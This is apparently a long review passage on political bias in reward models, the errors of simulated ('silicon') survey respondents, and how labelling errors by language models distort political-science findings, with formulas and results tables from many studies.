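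Fulay and colleagues first tested three published reward models, which score answers during preference tuning. The models, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects, had been trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave left-leaning statements a higher average score than right-leaning ones. The gap was wider in the larger models, though the three also differed in their training data and methods.

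Preference data mix many goals, so the researchers next trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four collections:

- TruthfulQA, questions designed to draw out false answers
- FEVER, claims about people and things in Wikipedia
- SciQ, science questions
- about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that they had generated with GPT-4 and Gemini.

They removed the little political content they found, about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other collections. They then trained Pythia models of three sizes on each collection, five times each with different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones.

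The lean varied by topic. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much higher or lower each model scored right-leaning statements than left-leaning ones on each topic. For the three published models, right-leaning statements scored about 1.37 points lower on climate change but 0.13 higher on taxes. For the truth-trained models, whose scores varied much less, they scored 0.23 points lower on labour unions and 0.15 higher on the death penalty.

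### How wording could produce or hide the result

A reward model reacts to everything in a statement, including its phrasing. Let $p$ be the extra reward it gives to left-wing positions as such, and $w$ the reward it gives to some feature of wording. If a share $f_L$ of left statements and $f_R$ of right statements have that feature, the gap between the average scores is

$$\bar r_L - \bar r_R = p + w\,(f_L - f_R).$$

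Suppose a model has no political preference, so $p = 0$, but deducts 0.3 points from statements with hostile verbs such as "distort" and "waste". If 60% of right statements and 20% of left ones contain such verbs, left statements score $-0.3 \times (0.2 - 0.6) = 0.12$ points higher on average, and the model looks biased. The same deduction can hide a real bias. If the model favours left positions by 0.12 points, but 60% of left statements and 20% of right ones contain hostile verbs, the two effects cancel and the model looks neutral.

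These shares are invented, but the sample pairs do show the risk. In several of them, the left statement supports something, such as universal basic income, clean energy, public transport or paid family leave, and the right statement opposes it. A reward model that simply scored approval higher than criticism would favour the left statement in all of these pairs. Fulay and colleagues themselves warn that generated data may contain agreement bias.

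*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects that play similar roles on opposite political sides, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and has the model argue both for and against each. Because both sides receive equal praise and criticism, a preference for praise cannot be mistaken for a political preference.

Fulay and colleagues tested for one kind of wording artefact. False statements might, for example, contain more words like "no" and "not". If right-leaning statements did too, a model trained on truthfulness data could give them lower scores for their vocabulary alone. To check, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each truthfulness collection, using only counts of single words and sequences of two or three words, and applied it to TwinViews. If it leaned the same way as the Pythia models, word patterns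 would be enough to explain the lean.

It leaned the same way with the facts that GPT-4 and Gemini generated, so artefacts are the most likely explanation there. With the other three collections, its results had no clear relation to those of the Pythia models. Short word patterns in the truthfulness data are therefore unlikely to explain most of the left lean.

The test does not rule out effects from other kinds of wording. A sequence of three words cannot show whether a statement gives a reason, how confident it sounds or whether it imitates the other side's style. The Pythia models may also have acquired a preference for certain styles during their original training on general text, which a classifier without that training could not detect. The test also did not cover the three published reward models, since the classifier was trained only on truthfulness data.

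The reversals on taxes and the death penalty are some further evidence that left statements were not simply better written throughout. If they had been, they should have led on every topic. The effect of wording could still differ between topics, because GPT-3.5 may have phrased the two sides of the tax debate differently from the two sides of the climate debate. The finding that these reward models score TwinViews' left statements higher overall is solid, but it is less certain how much of that preference is for left-wing positions. Testing the models on pairs written or rewritten by people from both sides would be the natural way to find out.

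### How other collections balance the sides

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) built partisan datasets to deliberately push language models to the left or right. They started with real posts from Truth Social for the right and from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums for the left. Llama 3 70B scored each post from 0 to 3: 0 if it had no political content, 1 if it expressed the other side's politics, 2 if it could express the intended ideology, and 3 if it did so strongly and explicitly. Llama then wrote an instruction that the post could answer, along with one reply from the same side and one from the opposing side. The final datasets had 2,800 of these triplets for the right and 2,300 for the left.

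Their printed prompt for the opposing reply, unlike the one for TwinViews, asks for similar length and similar "argument points", but the results are uneven. In a pair about President Biden's policies, one reply lists devastating consequences that harmed millions of Americans, and the other nearly mirrors it with positive consequences that improved millions of lives. Another pair, about how the writer makes sure that sources are credible, is parallel in form but presents the conservative writer as partisan and the opposing writer as careful. The conservative writer chooses think tanks that share their values, along with Fox News and Breitbart, while the opposing writer checks several reputable outlets and fact-checking sites against one another and looks for a record of fairness.

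Since Llama both filtered the posts and wrote the replies, how it represented each party affected every step. Agiza and colleagues showed that models trained on the data moved in the intended political direction, according to GPT-4's ratings and the Political Compass. This confirms that the replies have the intended slant, but not that they are equally well argued. The paper's appendix is also an unreliable record of the method. Its prompt for same-side replies in the right-leaning set tells Llama to support the Democratic Party, but the sample replies are inconsistent with that instruction.

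Another way to make left and right statements comparable is to base both on the same news event. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to write left and right statements on 970 headlines from AllSides, a site that rates the politics of news outlets. The prompts defined each side with keywords, such as "equality" and "market". The shared headlines keep the topic the same, and the keywords make the meaning of "left" and "right" explicit. However, if GPT-4o keeps repeating the keywords, a classifier could learn to detect those words instead of political slant.

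In *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, Flechtner (2025) used GPT-4o to write statements representing five political camps rather than two sides. The statements were for a survey on health care costs in a Swiss citizens' assembly. The survey measures whether participants come to agree on which reasons and policies matter, so it has to cover the whole debate. Flechtner collected 444,869 news articles in German, French and Italian and divided the outlets into the five camps, from left to right. For each camp, GPT-4o received the most relevant paragraphs and the name of the camp's political leaning, then wrote five statements on each of eight themes. This produced 200 statements, 40 from each camp regardless of how much its outlets had published. Experts then chose 28, balancing ideologies and themes.

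To test the method, Flechtner repeated it on food policy with the smaller GPT-4o mini and compared the output with a survey that a researcher had written by hand. By Flechtner's own reading, 20 of the 41 human statements and seven of the eight policy options had an acceptable counterpart in the output. The model produced too few pessimistic or negative statements, and none that matched fringe views such as the claim that a warmer climate will benefit food production. The newspapers may not have contained such views, or the model may have left them out. Equal quotas cannot correct this, because they set only the number of statements per camp and not which views are included. A participant who holds one of the missing views would not find it in the survey.

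In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) gave the most detailed instructions on tone. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write 2,000 short questions on 25 families of US issues and label the wording of each question as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They told the model to keep the sizes of the three groups within ten questions of each other, and not to make either side's questions consistently more extreme, hostile or emotional. They also warned it against presenting left-wing positions as compassion or rights and right-wing ones as punishment or restriction.

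The examples in the same prompt partly conflict with that rule. On abortion, the left-leaning question is about "protecting abortion rights" and the right-leaning one about "restricting abortion". On immigration, they are about "creating a path to citizenship" and "cracking down on illegal immigration", respectively. Only the gun examples reverse the pattern, with "stricter gun control" on the left and "protecting gun rights" on the right. Models tend to imitate examples, so these may have influenced the output as much as the rule did. GPT-5.6 Sol also assigned the labels and had to verify its own output, and the paper reports no separate check of the leanings.

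Gaebler and colleagues first rated the answers to these questions with a single score for political balance, but replaced it with two, one for how fully a text develops the left-wing argument and one for the right-wing argument. A single score cannot distinguish a text that argues both sides well from one that argues neither. An audit of the paired statements in TwinViews could also score each side's argument separately, to show whether pairs like the one on public transport are exceptions.

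Uneven wording is less of a problem in their study than it could be in TwinViews. They trained several versions of a model to favour liberal or conservative arguments to different degrees, and asked them all the same questions. A badly worded question affects every version, so it has little effect on the comparison between them. In TwinViews, the comparison is between the two sides' statements, so any difference in their wording directly affects the result.

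## Errors in simulated survey respondents

A silicon sample can misrepresent the public in three ways: the average answer can be wrong, the answers can vary too little, and the relation between people's traits and their opinions can be wrong. Researchers who check only the average can miss the other two errors. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are equally large. If every simulated Democrat supports it and every simulated Republican opposes it, total support is 50% in both the real and the simulated sample. But the simulation widens the gap between the parties from 40 percentage points to 100 and omits the 30% of each party who disagree with their party's majority.

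### Building a silicon sample

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling with GPT-3. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the recorded traits of one participant in a real survey, such as age, race, income and party.
2. Write them into a persona prompt.
3. Add the survey question and record the model's answer.
4. Repeat this for every participant.
5. Compare the simulated answers with the real ones, both overall and within each group.

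Argyle and colleagues wrote their personas in the first person, for example: "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican."

They took the traits from real participants because the people who write online are not a cross-section of the public. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a person's background, the overall vote is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

Drawing the backgrounds from a representative survey corrects $P(B)$, the mix of people, but not $P(V \mid B)$, how people with each background vote, which still comes from the model. Suppose half of all voters are over 50, but they wrote only a fifth of the training text. Simulating the right number of older voters corrects their underrepresentation. But if 70% of the simulated older voters back a candidate whom only 55% of real older voters support, that error remains.

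The method therefore depends on what Argyle and colleagues call algorithmic fidelity, which is how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in real groups. They propose four criteria. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the persona's traits from the model's answers. The answers should follow naturally from the prompt, and traits, opinions and behaviour should be related as they are in human data. They set no numerical thresholds and do not claim that a model can simulate a particular individual.

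### What GPT-3 got right

In their first experiment, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 simulate respondents to a survey that had asked Americans for four words describing each party's supporters. One simulated strong Republican described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. A simulated strong Democrat called Republicans ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. The researchers then showed 2,873 people 7,675 lists written by humans or GPT-3. They judged that 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's came from a human, a difference well within chance.

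GPT-3's lists evidently looked human, but this is only weak evidence that they represented opinion well, because four words give a reader little information and a stereotype can be as believable as a real answer. If many simulated Republicans had produced the same plausible list, each copy could still have seemed human when read on its own.

The second experiment used participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, and covered the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) explain in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that Argyle and colleagues compared real and predicted votes using tetrachoric correlations. This statistic treats each either-or choice as falling on one side of a cutoff on a continuous scale, here the strength of a preference for one candidate, and estimates how closely the two underlying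 scales agree. Argyle and colleagues found the same patterns of relationships in GPT-3's answers as in people's. However, the personas included party and ideology, and *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) points out that such traits can supply much of the information needed to predict a political answer.

### A harder test with ChatGPT

A later experiment used a question with more room for error, the ANES feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the traits of 7,530 real participants from 2016 and 2020, including party and ideology, and had it rate 16 groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants. They collected 30 sets of ratings for each participant, about 3.6 million ratings in total.

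Each simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average, though that is a loose standard when a standard deviation is roughly 20 points. The errors were larger within the parties, some reaching 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats rated liberals more warmly and conservatives more coldly than real Democrats do, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme.

The ratings also varied too little, which can ruin the planning of a real survey. The researchers imagined a study testing whether partisans' preference for their own side had grown since 2012. For a 99% chance of detecting a change of $d$ points at the usual significance level, when individual scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the study needs about

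$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 2.33)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

respondents. In the human data, $d$ was 7.8 and $\sigma$ was 31.4, so the study would need about 300 people. ChatGPT's answers gave a larger change, 12.5, and a smaller spread, 16.1. By the researchers' calculation, only 33 people would then be enough. A team that trusted the simulation would run a survey far too small to find the real change.

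The relations between traits and ratings were also often wrong. The researchers used regressions to estimate how each trait affected warmth towards each group, with the other traits held constant. The simulated coefficient differed significantly from the human one in 48% of cases. In 32% of those, or about 15% of all cases, it also had the opposite sign, so a researcher using the simulated data would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

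The ratings were also unstable. The same prompt produced a different distribution in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model, and changing the prompt also affected the ratings. In later work, listing a persona's traits in a different order could move the overall result of a simulated poll by ten points or more. The thermometer experiment should have been easy, because it used a famous US survey from years covered by ChatGPT's training text.

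Simulations of German voters showed a similar imbalance between groups. Researchers had several models answer open-ended questions from the German Longitudinal Election Study as members of different population groups. Llama did best, especially for groups whose members largely agreed with one another. It was more accurate for supporters of left-leaning parties.

### Wrong averages

Newer models still make these errors. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center test of digital twins, simulated respondents that each represent a particular person. Pew gave a model the demographic profile and earlier answers of each member of its survey panel and had it complete new questionnaires as that person. Even with this information, the twins estimated public opinion poorly.

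The size of the error depends heavily on the question. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system called THESEUS. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as expected if the error is systematic.

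Election results provide a check on simulated polls that does not depend on another survey. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls of 14 races had a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls on the same day. Fourteen races are too few to measure the difference precisely. Voting is also among the subjects that models have the most text to learn from. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* found that simulated answers about brands and new products were much worse than those about politics.

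Bang and colleagues made the broadest recent measurements, mostly by asking models to estimate the share of people choosing each option rather than to answer as individuals. On 961 questions from older surveys, the sixteen models' estimates were about as accurate as surveys of between 6 and 23 real respondents, depending on the model. Using another population's real answers to the same question was about as accurate as surveying 10 people, which was better than any of the five open-weight models. Simulating a panel of sixteen personas did not consistently improve on asking for the shares directly.

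A model's average worth in respondents can also hide serious failures. The best model was worth 23 respondents on average and did better than that on three out of four questions, but the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its squared error. Even this model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on the Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and GlobalOpinionQA collections, which cover populations with less presence online.

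Comparing two models is a poor way to find the questions they get wrong, because they often make the same mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Bang and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learn from much the same public record and so lack the same information.

### Too little variety

Simulated respondents tend to give the answer typical of their profile, even though real people with the same background often disagree. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured this with 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on one participant in the European Social Survey, which covered 28 countries. It compared each simulated respondent's answers to 15 questions about attitudes with the participant's own.

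The study estimated the average answer for each profile and compared it with the answers people and models gave. The correlation was 0.44 for the real participants, 0.55 for GPT-5-mini and 0.59 for Gemini. The profile average therefore predicts about 19% of the variation in real answers (the square of the correlation), compared with 30% for GPT-5-mini and 35% for Gemini. Yet the simulated answers were barely related to those of the people they were supposed to represent.

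*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) warns that making individual predictions more accurate can reduce variety further. Suppose 60% of a group answers "yes", and nothing in the profiles distinguishes these people from the rest. A model that always answers "yes" matches 60% of the group, but its answers have no variety. A model that answers "yes" for a random 60% of the group reproduces the real split, but matches only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$.

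A simulation can also reproduce the split on every question and still contain implausible respondents. If half the public wants lower taxes, half wants lower spending, and these are mostly the same people, a model that assigns the two answers independently will get both totals right but produce too many respondents who want one without the other. Kumagae and Kaneko looked for this problem by comparing whole sets of answers. They simulated respondents with six models, using 100 questions each from the World Values Survey and the ANES.

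For each real respondent, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and recorded the distance between them. They also measured the distance to the nearest other real respondent. The respondent coverage gap is

$$\frac{d_{95}(\text{real} \to \text{simulated})}{d_{95}(\text{real} \to \text{real})},$$

where $d_{95}$ is the distance that only 5% of people exceed. A second sample of real people should score about 1. A higher score means that the simulation contains nobody similar to some real respondents. Reversing the numerator, so that it runs from simulated to real respondents, gives the off-support ratio, which rises when the model invents combinations of answers far from any real person's.

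| Source of respondents | World Values: coverage gap | World Values: off-support | ANES: coverage gap | ANES: off-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 0.994 | 1.370 | 1.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 0.840 | 1.353 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 0.992 | 1.347 | 1.213 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 0.793 | 1.332 | 0.942 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.013 | 1.346 | 1.144 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 0.722 | 1.277 | 0.853 |
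| Independent draws from real answers | 1.158 | 0.989 | 1.250 | 1.078 |
| Draws that also copy links between pairs of questions | 1.041 | 0.946 | 1.091 | 0.976 |

All six models left a larger gap than a crude program that drew each answer independently from the real distribution. Unlike the models, the program used the real answers, which gave it an advantage. But its respondents are random mixtures of opinions, so doing worse than it is a poor result.

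Llama's simulated respondents clustered around typical sets of answers, which gave a large coverage gap and a low off-support ratio. On the ANES, Qwen's were more often unlike any real respondent. Adjusting the models' answers to match the real totals on every question reduced the gap to 1.13–1.15 on the World Values Survey and 1.18–1.23 on the ANES. Wrong totals therefore explained part of the gap, but the remainder was larger than the gap for the program that copied links between questions. Stronger models, more reasoning and a full history of earlier answers helped in some cases, but none of these outperformed that program either.

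### Wrong relations between traits and answers

When simulated people follow their profiles too closely, they can become caricatures of their groups. One measure of this is the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups. In the example at the start of this section, party accounts for 16% of the variation in the real answers and 100% in the simulated ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, calculated this share for two Claude and two Llama models, using ten questions from the General Social Survey of Americans and 16 from the World Values Survey. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers.

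That is an extreme case, but models exaggerated the role of demographics for nearly every combination of question and group. The more capable models did so at least as strongly as the smallest. Bang and colleagues found that larger models estimate overall opinion more accurately, but this does not imply that they represent the opinions of individual groups more accurately.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common real answer among people with the same traits. On the American questions, the models at best matched the table in predicting individuals' answers. On the World Values questions, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than this kind of simple baseline. In a marketing exercise, the models failed to pick the group most worth targeting in 50–72% of cases.

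Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that Pew's digital twins similarly exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. Errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults, so even if a national figure were correct, the figures for these groups might not be.

In other tests, models made the differences between groups too small. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave models eight of each respondent's earlier answers and up to 15 demographic traits, and tested them on 1,000 Pew panellists and 1,513 Americans in an international survey. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were largest for religious affiliation and ethnic origin. THESEUS also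 pulled every party towards an even split. Its error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, about twice its overall error of 6.6.

The subject of the question explains at least part of this disagreement. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality US and Canadian surveys on seven topics, including health, crime, employment and politics. The same models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others. They rarely identified which groups differed most. Methods may also matter, since Wang and colleagues used the probability of every possible answer, which preserves more uncertainty than a single reply does.

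In Ratto's comparison, the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than simply giving each group the survey's overall average. Suppose 60% of the public and 55% of low-income people support a policy. The overall average is off by 5 points for the low-income group. If the word "low-income" shifts a model's estimate too far, to 40%, the model is off by 15. Using the average does require a real survey. In a separate test on more than 70,000 answers from the World Values Survey, adding personas to two open-weight models brought no clear overall improvement.

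The errors are also larger for some groups than for others. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, the models' answers did not show real differences in access to services. In Verasight's earlier tests, errors averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest. Academic researchers found that accuracy fell for uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans. The groups that are hardest to interview are often those that models simulate worst, which undermines one of the main attractions of silicon samples.

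Researchers often validate a simulation by checking whether it reproduces known differences between groups. Wang and colleagues showed a weakness in this check by keeping each respondent's earlier answers in the prompt but attaching another respondent's demographic profile. They found more group differences when they grouped the simulated answers by the profile shown than when they grouped the same answers by the respondents' true traits. The answers depended more on the demographic label than on the person being simulated. A simulation can therefore reproduce the expected disagreement between Democrats and Republicans simply because the prompts contain the words "Democrat" and "Republican".

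### Where simulated respondents can help

The case for simulated respondents is strongest in pilot work. Argyle and colleagues argued that researchers could use GPT-3 to explore hypotheses about US politics before paying to test them on people. If the simulated answers show that a draft question is easy to misread or lacks a suitable answer option, the researcher can fix it before the real survey, even if the average answer is off by 8 points. Errors can do harm in other preparatory tasks, such as the calculation that gave a sample size of 33 people instead of about 300.

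Models can also do well on questions that pollsters ask often, as THESEUS did on presidential approval. Memory probably explains some of this. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes that Bang and colleagues tested. A recent poll result is usually available for such questions and is often better. On 44 questions that one poll repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was worth 286 respondents, while models that were not given it were worth 18 to 86.

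Giving a model more information about a person can improve its predictions of that person's answers. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* describes an experiment in which a model predicted how 1,052 US adults answered General Social Survey questions. The model was 60.4% accurate when given only demographic traits and 72.8% accurate when given both interviews and other survey answers. People who took the survey twice gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, so 72.8% is fairly close to the practical limit. But the more accurate simulation required interviewing all 1,052 people first, which removes much of the saving from simulating respondents. If an interview already covers a question, the model may be copying the answer instead of predicting it.

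The most promising use of a model is to combine it with a real survey, and the methods for correcting simulated answers build on this idea. When Bang and colleagues had the strongest model estimate opinion within a subgroup, its estimate was as accurate as interviewing 27 members of that group. Using the survey's overall result as the estimate was as accurate as interviewing 15. When the prompt included that overall result, the model's estimate was as accurate as interviewing 163. Bang and colleagues still advise researchers to keep real interviews for underrepresented groups and for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

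## Errors in labels given to political texts

Researchers who label political texts usually want an overall result, such as the share of posts that contain hate speech or the difference between two parties' manifestos. That result can be badly wrong even when most of the labels are right. Suppose a model labels 90% of posts correctly, and the other 10% are all harmless conservative posts that it labels as hate speech. A study based on those labels would greatly overstate how much hate speech conservatives post.

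### The early case for labelling by prompt

A labelling prompt often includes the codebook written for human annotators, which defines each label. The labels can be simple or fine-grained. Hilbig's benchmark includes Spanish tweets about protests, which the model labels as toxic or not, and answers from the British Election Study, which it sorts into 50 issue categories. Before language models, researchers paid trained assistants or online crowd workers for such labels, or used human labels to train a supervised classifier, a program built for one labelling task.

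Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media platforms moderate content, and the codebook they had written for their own research assistants. The model labeled whether a text was relevant, what topic it covered, whether it supported repealing Section 230 (a US law central to content moderation), and whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution. On average, it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, and each label cost less than a third of a cent. On the relevance tasks, it labeled between 59% and 83% of texts correctly, depending on the collection.

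"ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks" measured accuracy only on texts where both trained annotators agreed, which makes the model look better by leaving out many of the hardest cases. It also reported that ChatGPT gave the same label in two runs for 91–97% of texts, while pairs of trained annotators agreed on 79% and pairs of crowd workers on 56%. This comparison also favors the model, because a model can repeat the same mistakes in both runs.

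*ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) used a task with a known answer to avoid relying on human labels. GPT-4 guessed whether each of 500 tweets by US senators came from a Democrat or a Republican. In the published version, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2024), GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the majority verdict of three experts, 85.4% for that of ten crowd workers, and 80.8% for a supervised classifier. GPT-4 also had the highest accuracy in ten other countries, although its lead over the supervised classifiers was not always significant.

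Some of GPT-4's correct guesses depended on knowledge of US politics. Two of the three experts attributed a tweet about Down Syndrome Awareness Month to a Democrat. GPT-4 correctly chose Republican and, when asked why, linked the subject to opposition to abortion. GPT-4 may also have guessed some tweets correctly from memory, since they were public before its training. To check for this, Törnberg ran a similar analysis on randomly selected users.

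*Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators* (2023), however, compared ChatGPT and open models with supervised classifiers on tweets from US news media and found that the classifiers consistently did better. Törnberg offers a likely explanation for such conflicting results. A classifier trained on human coders' labels also learns their mistakes, which gives it an advantage when the same coders' labels are used as the correct answers.

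Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested language models as annotators or gave advice on using them. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of the 85 did not discuss validating the model.

### How labelling errors change a total

A labelling model can make two kinds of error with a harmful label such as "hate speech". The false benign rate (FBR) is the share of truly harmful texts that it labels harmless, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of harmless texts that it labels harmful. Both rates also apply to toxicity classifiers used as filters. If $p$ is the true prevalence of harmful texts, the prevalence estimated from the model's labels is

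$$\hat p = p\,(1-\text{FBR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FAR}.$$

The first term counts the harmful texts that the model catches, and the second adds the harmless texts that it wrongly flags. The estimate is correct whenever the number of harmful texts missed equals the number of harmless texts flagged, even if both numbers are large.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) audited three small open models, each with about seven billion parameters, on TweetEval, a standard set of tweet-labelling tasks. In the hate-speech sample of 500 tweets, 43% were hateful according to the gold labels.

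| Model | False benign rate | False alarm rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 0.316 | 0.239 | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 0.051 | 0.604 | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.065 | 0.533 | 70.6% |

For Zephyr, the formula gives $0.43 \times 0.684 + 0.57 \times 0.239 = 0.43$, which matches the true figure because Zephyr's errors cancel out. It missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and flagged about 68 of the 285 harmless ones. Mistral caught nearly all the hateful tweets but also flagged most of the harmless ones, so its estimate is $0.43 \times 0.949 + 0.57 \times 0.604 = 0.75$.

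Zephyr's errors cancel out only at this prevalence. In a collection where 10% of tweets are hateful, the same error rates would give an estimate of 28%. The balance also does not carry over to similar tasks. When labelling offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others.

Comparisons between groups are also at risk. If the two error rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one estimate from the other gives

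$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - \text{FBR} - \text{FAR}).$$

With Zephyr's rates, the last factor is 0.445, so a real difference of 20 percentage points would appear as a difference of about 9 points. A study could easily miss a smaller difference.

If a model's error rates differ between political groups, its labels can show a difference between the groups that does not exist. Suppose 5% of both liberal and conservative posts are hateful, and a model misses 20% of the hateful posts on each side. If it also wrongly flags 5% of harmless liberal posts and 10% of harmless conservative ones, the estimated share of hateful posts is 8.75% for liberals and 13.5% for conservatives. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal this political slant in the labels.

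Kotte suggests that training models to avoid harm could cause both patterns, by making some reluctant to apply a harsh label and others too quick to apply it. The audit cannot test this because the three models differ in base model, data and further training.

### Drift towards neutral labels

All three models erred in the same direction when labelling political positions. Kotte had them label 280 tweets as for abortion, against it, or neither. The gold labels were 67.5% against, 16.4% for and 16.1% neither. The models labelled far fewer tweets as against and too many as neither. The table shows the percentage that each model labelled as against abortion under four prompts.

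| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Told to value safety, fairness and avoiding harm | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| Told to act as a text-classification function | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Told to reason briefly before answering | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

Two-thirds of the tweets in the collection oppose abortion, but a researcher relying on the models' labels would usually report that opponents are a minority. None of the prompts fixed this problem. Asking the models to reason first helped Mistral and hurt Qwen, while emphasizing safety hurt Mistral and helped Qwen. For Mistral, the choice of prompt alone changed the estimate by almost 17 points.

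This drift could mean that the models avoid attributing strong views to people, or that they and the human annotators had different standards for what counts as a position. The prompt listed the three labels but gave no instructions for tweets that only hint at a view. If the annotators inferred views from hints more readily than the models did, the models would choose "neither" more often even without any bias against strong positions. The result also comes from one topic, one platform and three small models that were already old by 2026, and Kotte does not claim that it holds for larger models.

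### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

Baumann and colleagues measured how often labelling errors change the conclusion of a study. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, many of them political, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with the labels from every combination of model and prompt.

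Baumann and colleagues call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. They counted three kinds of error: finding a significant difference that the human labels do not show, missing a difference that they do show, and finding a difference in the opposite direction. The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels show no difference and one for those where they do.

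| Source of labels | Overall risk | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The random labels in the table miss nearly every real difference but rarely create a false one, because they are unrelated to the groups being compared. GPT-4o's labels create false differences more than three times as often, so its mistakes must often affect one group more than the other, as in the example of liberal and conservative posts.

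Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was usually wrong. Estimates from GPT-4o's labels were off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% were within 10% of the value from the human labels.

The 31% figure includes borderline errors, in which a result just reaches significance with human labels and just fails to with a model's labels, though the evidence is almost the same. False differences were most common in such cases, at close to 70%. But error rates stayed substantial further from the threshold, so borderline results do not account for all the errors. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology.

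Researchers who want a particular result can exploit this variation. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of hypotheses. Researchers could also reverse real differences in 68.3% of cases. High success rates are unsurprising with at least 90 combinations to choose from (18 models and five or more prompts), but the seven best models alone still produced false differences for 69.7% of hypotheses. Readers who see only the final choice cannot tell whether other combinations were tried. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to register their models and prompts in advance and to report every combination they try.

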